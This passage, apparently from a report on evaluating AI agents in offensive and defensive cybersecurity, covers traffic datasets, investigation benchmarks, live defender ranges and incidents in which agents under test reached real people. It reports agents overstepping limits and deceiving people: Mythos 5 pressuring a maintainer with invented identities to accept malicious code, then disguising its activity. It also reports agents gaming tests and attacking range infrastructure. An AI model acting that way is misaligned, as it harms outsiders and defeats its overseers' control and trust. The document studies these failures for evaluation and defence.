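Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the models probably learned from much of the same material and may share its mistakes. The result also depends on how many models had to agree. Khanom and colleagues say that accepting two votes out of four would have added 12% to the 68 techniques that were at least partly visible, and that requiring all four would have removed 35%. The total could therefore have ranged from about 44 to 76 techniques, or 21% to 36% of the list.

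The line between "visible" and "partly visible" is even less certain. The models were instructed to assume encryption where it is common, and to choose "partly visible" if only details such as timing would remain observable. But the instructions also listed Web Protocols (T1071.001), command and control through web traffic, as an example of a fully visible technique. Most web traffic is encrypted, so by the study's own rules this technique should probably have been labeled only "partly visible".

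Attackers who target banks also differ from attackers in general. The study left out insurers, investment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges, and a list based on attacks on hospitals or factories would include other techniques. The finding that most techniques leave no clear evidence in traffic seems likely to hold for other targets, because so much of ATT&CK concerns activity on machines, but the exact percentages may differ.

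### Five collections of traffic

Researchers train and test detection software on recorded traffic with labelled attacks. Khanom and colleagues checked five such datasets for the 68 techniques that were at least partly visible. The same four models classified the evidence for each technique in each dataset as direct, indirect or absent. For example, repeated failed logins count as direct evidence of Brute Force. Records of general scanning are only indirect evidence of Network Service Discovery (T1046), because they suggest a search for services but don't explicitly show one.

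The team gave each technique a priority score from 0 to 100. Up to 40 points depended on how many of the selected groups and malware families use it, up to 40 on the importance of its tactic and up to 20 on the number of different groups. They then calculated

coverage = 100 × (total score of the techniques with direct or indirect evidence) / (total score of all the techniques)

If there were only three techniques, with scores of 80, 60 and 20, a dataset with evidence of the first and third would have a coverage of (80 + 20)/(80 + 60 + 20), or 62.5%.

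The best dataset, UNSW-NB15 from 2015, scored 82.2%, but only 18.4 points of that came from direct evidence. The formula gives indirect evidence full credit, which inflates the total. Khanom and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on this dataset might learn to flag that something is wrong without learning to identify the technique.

CTU-13, a collection of traffic from networks of hijacked computers, scored 49.4%, with 9.0 points from direct evidence. Its labels describe whole campaigns rather than single actions, and the models split two against two on 34 of the 68 techniques. The study counted a split between "direct" and "none" as "indirect", and excluded a technique only when the split was between "indirect" and "none". It excluded 12 techniques in all, so at least 22 of the 34 disputed techniques must have counted as indirect coverage. Much of CTU-13's score may therefore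 come from disagreement about what its labels mean.

CIC-DDoS2019 covered only 10.1%. It contains denial-of-service attacks, which are easy to recognise in traffic, and the models agreed about it more than about any other dataset. Its low score shows that it suits a different purpose. Khanom and colleagues argue that banks relying on such a dataset remain vulnerable to the other 89.9%. The study can't establish this, because it measured what the recordings contain but didn't test any detector on them.

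The other two datasets were CICIDS2017, which also covers general company attacks, and UWF-ZeekData22, the only one of the five built around ATT&CK. Direct coverage was below 19% in every dataset, including UWF-ZeekData22. None had direct evidence of Application Layer Protocol (T1071), the general technique of hiding command and control in ordinary kinds of traffic. Exfiltration and Discovery had the best coverage, while Initial Access and Impact were poorly represented. None of the datasets has clearly labelled attacks on ATMs or SWIFT messages, and the researchers want new datasets that do.

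All five recordings also predate attacks by language-model agents. They contain no examples of how an agent scans a network or what it does after a failed login, so a detector's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would recognise an agent.

### How noisy agents are

Several of the tests described earlier suggest that agents are noisy, meaning that their attacks produce a lot of activity that defenders could notice. In Happe and Cito's runs, about a quarter of the most frequent labels were Network Share Discovery or Active Scanning, both of which usually involve contacting many machines.

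Liu and colleagues report that agents in AgentCyberRange repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in logs. The honeypots are better evidence than the log warnings because ordinary employees have no reason to connect to a honeypot. Some of the ranges also had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or heavy scanning. Liu and colleagues conclude that operating quietly remains an open challenge for agents, but they don't report how often the alarms went off or how a human attacker would have compared. The scoring also had no penalty for alarms, so agents had little reason to be careful. Because some warnings came from software on the machines, a network sensor alone might have missed some of what a defender in the range could see.

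*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The best public models could then complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company, and none had finished it.

The leading models have since completed attacks on whole networks, so the remark no longer describes them. On 1 December the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. There doesn't seem to be a newer public measurement of whether the attacks have also become quieter.

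A better model could well produce less conspicuous traffic, because it should waste fewer attempts on the wrong machines and make fewer failed logins. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy much faster than GPT-6 Astra, which is compatible with less wasted activity, though solving time is a poor substitute for a record of the traffic. But even a very capable agent has to find machines and connect to them, which are the stages most visible in traffic. Irregular's tests of evasion found almost no improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra did far better on Zero Energy. Hacking skill can evidently improve a lot without a similar improvement in avoiding detection.

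Some intrusions were probably never easy to detect in network traffic. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies got into real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as exposed login details, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The banking study classes logins with valid details as hard to tell from normal use. An agent can therefore enter unnoticed and become easier to detect once it starts to explore the network, but a company with a sensor only at the edge would miss that later activity.

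Reports from real victims can't settle the matter either, because organisations can report only the attacks they notice. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The rise in reports could come from either loud attackers or a growing number of quiet ones.

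The March remark is probably still partly true, because scanning and lateral movement leave evidence whoever carries them out. To test it, evaluators would have to record traffic and alerts during each run and note how far the agent had got when the first useful alert appeared. They would also need realistic background traffic. In a range without simulated employees, almost every connection comes from the agent, so a scan that is obvious there could be much harder to detect on a company network with thousands of active users.

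## Agents as defenders

In many companies, alerts from network sensors and individual machines go to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who work out which ones indicate an attack. Evaluators have begun to test whether agents could do some of this work. Some give an agent the records of a past attack and ask it what happened. Others have one agent defend a cyber range while another attacks it.

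### Investigating raw traffic

*CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the raw traffic from 20 attacks on 13 services, such as databases and web servers. Each attack targeted a publicly known flaw. Fifteen of the attacks succeeded, and the other five failed, mostly because the service was running a version without the flaw.

The agents could read the captured packets (the small units in which data travels) and search the web. They had to answer four questions about each attack, and a program checked their answers by matching text. All three agent designs used GPT-4o:

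| Question | Simple loop | Loop with a running summary | Summary, with reasoning and action separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attack succeed? | 13.3% | 23.5% | 17.3% |
| Which service was the target? | 42.3% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Was the service vulnerable? | 42.8% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Which flaw did the attacker try to use? | 14.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The simplest design did best on three of the four questions. The other two designs produced about twice as much text and reached the length limit more often.

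These scores are worse than they look, because an agent that always answered "yes" would have been right about the attack's success in 15 of the 20 cases and about the service's vulnerability in 16. The first row may also contain a mistake, because its figures nearly match the average number of steps each agent took (13.3, 23.3 and 17.3).

The recordings contain only the attacker's traffic, so the agents didn't have to find the attack among ordinary activity. De Santis and colleagues also collected logs from the attacked services, but the agents used only the traffic.

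### Investigating logs and alerts

Most other tests use records that software has already extracted from machines and networks. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, simplifies the task most. It has 609 multiple-choice questions about reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs malicious software and records what it does. Another 588 questions are about published reports on attackers.

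A model got credit only if it chose all the correct options and no others. Models scored 23–34% on the sandbox reports and 43–53% on the published ones, while random guessing would have scored about 0.6% and 1.7%. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting employees who misuse their access, criticises this multiple-choice format because a model doesn't have to extract the evidence from raw records. Deason and colleagues accept that the format is less realistic, but chose it because the results are easy to repeat and interpret.

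*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires agents to search for the evidence. Its 57 database tables contain alerts and logs from eight simulated multi-stage attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. An agent starts with one alert and must answer a question about another, for example by following a user's name from a suspicious login to an email and then to a second account. The test set has 589 such questions.

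A correct answer scores 1. If the answer is wrong, the agent can still earn 0.4 for reporting the last finding on the way to the solution and 0.16 for the one before it, with each earlier finding worth 0.4 times the next. An agent that missed the answer but reported the last two findings would score 0.56. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, and GPT-4o scored 0.293. Because these averages include partial credit, they can be higher than the share of questions answered correctly.

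Agents depended heavily on the alerts. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with only alerts, 0.260 with both alerts and logs, and 0.213 with only logs. The alerts-only score is high partly because Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alerts. The drop without alerts still matters for defence, because a new kind of attack may not trigger any.

### Finding evidence and reporting it

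A correct answer to one question doesn't show that an agent can explain a whole intrusion. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reconstructs 56 attacks from public reports. A program generated 16.4 million log records for these attacks and the normal activity around them. Fewer than 0.07% of the records belong to an attack.

The agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the attack. It searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records for each claim. Those records must be enough to establish what the attacker did. For instance, if one record shows that process 412 created a file and another shows that process 412 was the web server, the report must cite both to establish that the web server created the file.

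Wang and colleagues measured two rates for the attacker's actions that the available records could establish:

- **Acquisition** is the share of these actions for which the agent's searches returned enough evidence.
- **Citation coverage** is the share for which the report cited enough evidence.

Across eleven models and seven sets of available records, acquisition averaged 44.3% and citation coverage 25.0%, so agents often retrieved the evidence and then left it out of the report. Acquisition can also overstate how much evidence the agents read, because it counts records that a search returned even if the agent never read them properly.

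Newer models did much better at searching. With all the records available, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. The fixed searches that start every investigation covered 16.4%, so both agents found much more evidence than they were given at the start. These comparisons use ten of the 56 attacks.

The study also shows how much network records add to records from the machines. Together they could establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions in these ten attacks. Machine records alone were enough for 85.3% and network records alone for 37.3%, including 25.3% that either kind could establish on its own. By subtraction, 60% of the actions could be established only from machine records, so an agent with only network records would miss most of an attack however well it searched. Another 12% could be established only from network records, so an agent without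 them would also miss some of the attack.

Removing the network records lowered average citation coverage only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%, on actions that the remaining records could still establish. But agents no longer properly documented 35.5% of the actions they had documented with full records, and newly documented actions made up for most of the loss. The two reports therefore covered different parts of the intrusion, though some of this difference may be ordinary variation, since Wang and colleagues compared separate runs.

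### When the model already knows the case

Public investigation exercises have the same memorisation problem as public hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on the first version of Splunk's Boss of the SOC, an exercise with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%.

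The researchers then asked the questions without giving the models any records or tools. Opus still scored 50.0% and Terra 18.4%. Some answers may be guessable from the questions, but guessing alone doesn't easily explain such a large gap between two strong models. Terra's score with records and tools is slightly lower than Opus's, but it is better evidence of investigative skill because Terra scored much lower without them.

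These are the main investigation tests, with the evidence each one provides:

| Test | Evidence | Raw traffic? | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA-bench | Captured packets from the attack | Yes | GPT-4o identified the service in 42.3% of cases |
| CyberSOCEval | Sandbox reports and published threat reports | No | Up to 34% and 53% of questions |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Alerts and logs | No | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 |
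| APTInvestBench | Logs from machines, applications and the network | No | GPT-6 Astra found evidence for 80.3% of actions |
| Boss of the SOC, version 1 | Searchable security records | No | Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of points |

Only CFA-bench requires agents to work from raw traffic. Its published results are for an old model, so they are weak evidence of how well a current agent could read the output of a passive network sensor.

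### Defending during an attack

A defender in a live network has to act before the attacker reaches the goal, whereas an investigator can take its time because the attack is over. The defender's own actions can also cause damage. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares attacks on the same networks with and without defending agents.

The first experiments used two of the MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, with 60 minutes per run. The researchers tried several ways of placing defenders that used the same model:

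| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine | $10.39; $1.85–2.30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $11; $63 |
| One agent with administrator access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $2.81; $1.31 |

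A defender on a single machine hardly helped in the larger network, where the attacker could use nine other web servers with the same flaw. One agent that controlled every machine stopped the attack completely and cost less than $3.

The defenders achieved complete success in the larger network by changing the firewall settings on all the machines so that every server became unreachable. This kept the attacker out, but it would be a serious problem in a real company because employees and customers would lose access too. The score counted only captured flags, so it didn't penalise defenders for shutting down the network.

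The study's measure also overstates defensive success. It counts every flag the attacker failed to capture, including those it missed without any opposition. A defender on the management database scored 33% for a run in which the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the same number as with no defence.

### Larger networks with a head start

The researchers then used two professional training networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a hospital organisation and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a full description of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker had to discover the internal network for itself.

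Some runs used Opus 4.6 as the defender. Others used alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

| Network | Defender | Machines compromised | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, better of two runs | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 3 of 15 | 4 h 10 min |
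| Two organisations | None, all sessions | 16, including one outside the original 15 | About 48 h |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

In the company network, Opus slowed the attacker and reduced the damage, but still lost. It changed the employees' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found one of the new administrator passwords in the recorded commands.

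With two organisations, the attacker compromised no machines when there was a defender and three in the first undefended session. That session is a fairer comparison than the undefended total of 16 machines, which took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours.

The two defended runs also ended in zero, but for different reasons. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine. In that run, the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. A defender's score can therefore include the effect of existing protections.

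Each defended condition had one run, so luck could explain some of the differences. The headline result, that defenders cut attackers' success to 0–55%, leaves out some of the study's runs, including the one where alias2-mini lost 11 of 13 machines.

Attacking agents sometimes exploited the test setup itself. In one run, the attacker shared a management machine with the defender and took the administrator passwords from the defender's instructions. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. Some attackers, when blocked, also attacked the systems that ran the range, until their instructions prohibited it.

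### Imitating known attackers

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used the same two networks in June to test whether agents could imitate real attacker groups. They gave Opus 4.6 instructions based on the ATT&CK pages for five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Each imitated group attacked each network once against each of the two defending models, for 20 runs in total. The attacks lasted about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

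The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The last column gives the share of the techniques observed in the company network that ATT&CK also lists for the imitated group:

| Imitated group | Company, Opus defending | Company, alias2-mini defending | Two organisations, Opus | Two organisations, alias2-mini | Techniques matching the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
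| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues counted all ten runs in the company network as wins for the attacker and all ten in the other network as successful defences or draws, but the split is less clear than these counts suggest. Under their rule, an attacker won by controlling the company's central account system or at least three machines. The imitation of APT44 controlled two machines in one company run, which they counted as a win, and two in the other network, which they counted as a defence. In the second case, the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

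**Adherence to ATT&CK profiles.** The matching percentage is the share of observed techniques that appear in the group's profile. For APT29, 33 of 41 matched, or 80%. A language model labeled the techniques from the logs, and a person checked the labels.

The researchers conclude that anyone with a suitable model could pass for one of these groups. But a high match doesn't show that an imitation is distinctive, because many attackers use the same common techniques. The runs all started with much the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was told to imitate. Showing that the instructions mattered would also require comparing each run with the other groups' profiles, and with runs by an agent that wasn't told to imitate any group. A more direct test would be to ask analysts to name the group from the records.

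The study measured stealth as the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response. It ranged from 8 minutes to about two hours, and the study lists four runs in which the defender never detected the attack. This time depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. Opus detected the imitation of APT41 in the company network after about 21 minutes, and alias2-mini never did.

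Early detection didn't guarantee a good result. After the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, the defender still lost all 12 machines, including its own.

### What decided the results

Balassone and colleagues attribute the outcomes to the networks' layout. In the company network, an attacker who controlled one machine could easily reach others. In the other network, separate segments and gateways mostly kept the attacker at the edge of the network. The overall pattern was the same whichever group the attacker imitated and whichever model defended.

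Layout is a plausible explanation, but the company network also had many default passwords, while the other network had strong ones, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of layout. To do that, an evaluator would have to give both networks the same passwords or change only the layout of one.

Within the company network, changing passwords before the attack made the biggest difference. In eight of the ten runs, attackers took over Velociraptor, a tool defenders use to manage and inspect machines, because its factory password still worked. They could then control other machines through what looked like normal administration. Opus lost an average of 4.6 machines, while alias2-mini, which often left factory passwords unchanged, lost an average of 9.8.

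The two defending models therefore performed quite differently, although the study describes them as strategically equivalent. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and supplies it to governments and other defenders. The June study declares no competing interests, but Alias Robotics benefits if readers conclude that its small model defends as well as a leading one. The counts of compromised machines on the company network don't support that conclusion.

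### How to judge a defender

An attacker needs only one route to the goal. If ten machines offer the same way in and a defender secures each with 95% reliability, the chance that all ten are secure is only about 60% (0.95^10), assuming independent failures. However, the attacker has to stay unnoticed through many steps, which gives the defender an advantage if it can respond effectively after noticing the attack.

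A defender can also fail when there is no attack. An evaluator therefore needs several measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed activity | Attacker actions that the agent doesn't find | About 56% on average in APTInvestBench |
| False alarms | Harmless activity that the agent reports as an attack | Models differed on this in OrgForge-IT |
| Delay | Time until detection, and then until the attacker is blocked | 32 minutes and another 16 for Opus with two organisations |
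| Disruption | People or services that the defender cuts off | Every server in the 30-machine network, with no effect on the score |
| Cost | Money spent on the defence | $1.31 to $63 for Opus in the 30-machine network |

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. If 700 of a million records (0.07%) belong to an attack, an agent that flagged 99% of them and 1% of the harmless records would produce 693 correct alarms and 9,993 false ones. Only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Wang and colleagues cite a real operations centre where 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high there.

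The live tests also make detection easier than it might be in practice. Attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* made a lot of noise despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably inflated the defenders' results.

### Why the scores can't be subtracted

It is tempting to take a model's attack score, subtract its defence score and read the result as an advantage for one side. Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on hacking challenges from Cybench and on the Boss of the SOC investigation. Here are some of their results, with the subtraction added:

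| Model | Attack | Defence | Attack minus defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | +13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | −17.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 88.4% | −88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier runs | 9.4% | 91.4% | −82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later runs | 87.2% | 78.8% | +8.4 |

Fable 5 looks like a pure defender only because it refused every hacking challenge. Refusals reflect the safeguards that apply to a particular user, not the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the challenges in the earlier runs but far fewer after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, and its result moved by 90 points and changed sign.

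Even without refusals, the two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of hacking challenges solved, and the second is the share of points earned on questions about two old incidents, parts of which models may remember. Making either test harder would change the difference between the percentages even if the models stayed the same.

A larger budget also raised the attack score more than the defence score. When Kassianik and colleagues counted only what Opus 4.8 had achieved for up to $0.80 per task, it scored 55.6% on attack and 91.3% on defence. With the full $2.10, it scored 74.4% and 93.9%. (The attack scores come from an earlier run than the one in the table.) The larger budget alone shrank the gap from about 36 points to 20. The extra money helped the model recover from false starts in the hacking challenges, but helped much less once an investigation had overlooked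 the right record.

Subtracting one result from another makes sense when both measure the same thing under the same conditions. In the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 flags without a defender and 18 with one on a web server, so the defender's net effect in that pair of runs was two fewer flags captured. A reliable comparison would need repeated runs with the same time limit. It would also need simulated employees doing ordinary work, since the defender saved the two flags by making the web server unreachable, even to itself.

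## What the results say about real attacks

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a protected network in all 12 of its runs. This result implies that real companies are in danger only if several other things are true. The skills it used have to work outside the test and against networks that somebody is defending. Attackers have to be able to get a version of the model, or of one like it, that will carry out attacks. Those attacks then have to be frequent and damaging enough to matter.

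According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that a system can do at least that much, and it supports statistical predictions about similar tasks from the same set. It is unclear how much of the ability carries over to another setting. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence about a thirteenth run there, but much weaker evidence about how the system would do on a bank's network.

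### Why a score may exaggerate the danger

The absence of defenders is probably the most important reason. In the live tests described earlier, adding a defending agent sometimes made no difference and sometimes stopped the attack, so no standard adjustment can correct a score from a range without defenders.

The Last Ones, MHBench, AgentCyberRange and RangeBench all have planted weaknesses, which guarantee that a usable attack path exists. If an agent succeeds in half of the networks that have such a path, but only 40% of real networks have a comparable one, it would succeed in 20% of real networks. Zero Energy has no planted path, which is the main reason its result is better evidence about real companies than the earlier results are.

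Memorisation is harder to judge, because only some of it makes a score misleading. A model that remembers the solution to a particular test has an advantage it won't have elsewhere, but knowledge of a famous software flaw is useful in real attacks because many companies still run software with old flaws.

Agents can also get credit without doing the intended work. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finding a shortcut through the test software takes some ingenuity, but the shortcut won't exist in a company's network. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

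Switching off the safeguards matters only when someone uses the result to predict what the public will do with the model. It doesn't distort the measurement of what the model can do.

### Why a score may understate it

As earlier sections showed, a capable model can fail because it refuses, has too small a token budget or runs in an unsuitable harness. These problems make failures hard to interpret but give little reason to doubt successes, since a model that finished a network did so despite any limits its budget and harness imposed.

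Most range tests also leave out human help. No model finished the simulated attack that the UK's NCSC reported on in March 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models did much worse when they had to do reverse engineering or manage several processes at once. A criminal group with one competent specialist could have that person do those steps and leave the rest to the model. A model that never completes an attack in testing can therefore still give attackers a lot of useful help.

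A full attempt in that assessment cost about £65. At that price, an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. An agent with a 10% chance of getting into each of 30 independent targets would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^30).

A model whose reasoning mentions a possible test could score too high or too low. It may take risks that a real intruder would avoid if it treats the network as fake, or hold back if it treats the exercise as a test of its own conduct. The best evidence about this comes from the investigation of a test that went wrong.

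### Tests that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a cyber evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The evaluation compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, investigators found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are only rough estimates of how often the models misbehave, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

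In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, so the agents had not escaped from anything. Their instructions also didn't prohibit deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

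Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during the company's own tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour to be misaligned, because the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, whereas in UK AISI's test Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards that episode as severe.

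OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident in July. Several of its models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment the company believed was isolated, but they reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Meta and Google have also reported incidents.

### Bad containment or bad behaviour

Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling OpenAI's models "rogue". They say the models followed instructions to find complicated paths through computer systems, and they blame the people who switched off safeguards without properly isolating the environment. Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* instead emphasize the agents.

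This account explains well why the incidents were possible but, according to experiments by UK AISI, explains less completely why the models acted as they did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary that the harness makes of a long run, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator producing all the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

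With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. About four additions were enough for it to give this answer more than half the time. When the summary also included a section stating that the model must not attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

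Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's reasoning as motivated because its mistakes about who was real always favoured continuing the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a simulated character, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model, so their explanation of the cause is tentative. But the behaviour is well documented, and better instructions alone would evidently not have prevented all of it.

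### What evaluators have changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October. It first made three changes, which UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

- **Internet access** is under tighter control. The institute used to grant it by default in its ranges and now requires a justification.
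- **Monitoring** takes place while the evaluation is running. In July, the institute had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm three days after the first unsanctioned action.
- **Test design** starts from the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. The institute also checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model described its actions as acceptable in its reasoning. A rule that limits which addresses an agent can contact doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. UK AISI (2026) similarly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

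The changes make the tests less representative of real attacks, because an agent without internet access, as in the Zero Energy runs, has less help than a criminal would. Evaluators could narrow this gap by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the range.

### What models state about being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the July incident was an isolated case. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a defined target and recorded whether it went after outsiders. The researchers read the models' full reasoning, which allowed them to count how often a model stated that its tool results were fabricated:

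| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model correctly identified its results as fabricated and might behave differently on the real internet. Even so, the outsiders were off limits under the rules of the task. Mythos 5's 60% is stronger evidence because the model rarely described its results as fabricated and had already attacked a real person in July.

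The low figures for Anthropic's newer models may mean that the models have improved, or that they recognised what the researchers were looking for. They raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The two models with zeros at the bottom of the table gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5's main stated reason was that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and so might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

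Models can find plenty of clues in a test environment. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide who was running it. The agent still named the institute, inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

A model that suspects it is being tested on a range could fail deliberately, and nobody can rule this out from the score alone. This mainly casts doubt on failures, since deliberate failure can't explain a success. But suspicion could still affect how a model succeeds, for instance by making it less careful to avoid detection. This is another reason to test agents against defenders who can shut them out.

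### Two documented attacks

The clearest public example of AI in a real multi-stage attack is the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a few of them.

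The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It did the reconnaissance, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials, moved through the networks, sorted the stolen data and documented what it had done. People built the software that directed the AI, and they misled it about the purpose of the work. They also stepped in at a few decision points. They had to check the AI's findings because it exaggerated some results and invented others.

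In range tests, too, people usually prepare the agent's tools, and the agent does the work inside the network. The main difference is that these attackers could check the agent's reports and catch false ones before acting on them, whereas an agent in a range has to notice its own mistakes.

The AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of how much an attack depended on people. If people made five decisions and the AI made thousands of requests, the AI did nearly all the work by volume, but the attack might still have failed without those five decisions.

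The campaign took place about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. Models that could not complete a weakly defended range on their own could already help with successful intrusions when people directed them against many targets. Anyone who waited for a model to finish a range before taking the risk seriously would have missed this campaign.

The second case is a breach of Mexican government infrastructure, which MITRE added to ATT&CK as a campaign in version 20. MITRE's release notes describe the breach as AI-assisted but don't specify which stages the AI carried out. The entry is therefore evidence that AI contributed to a real attack on a government, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

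### How results enter decisions

AI companies commonly set capability thresholds and promise stronger precautions if a model reaches one. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-protected systems and work out how to attack them without anyone directing it step by step.

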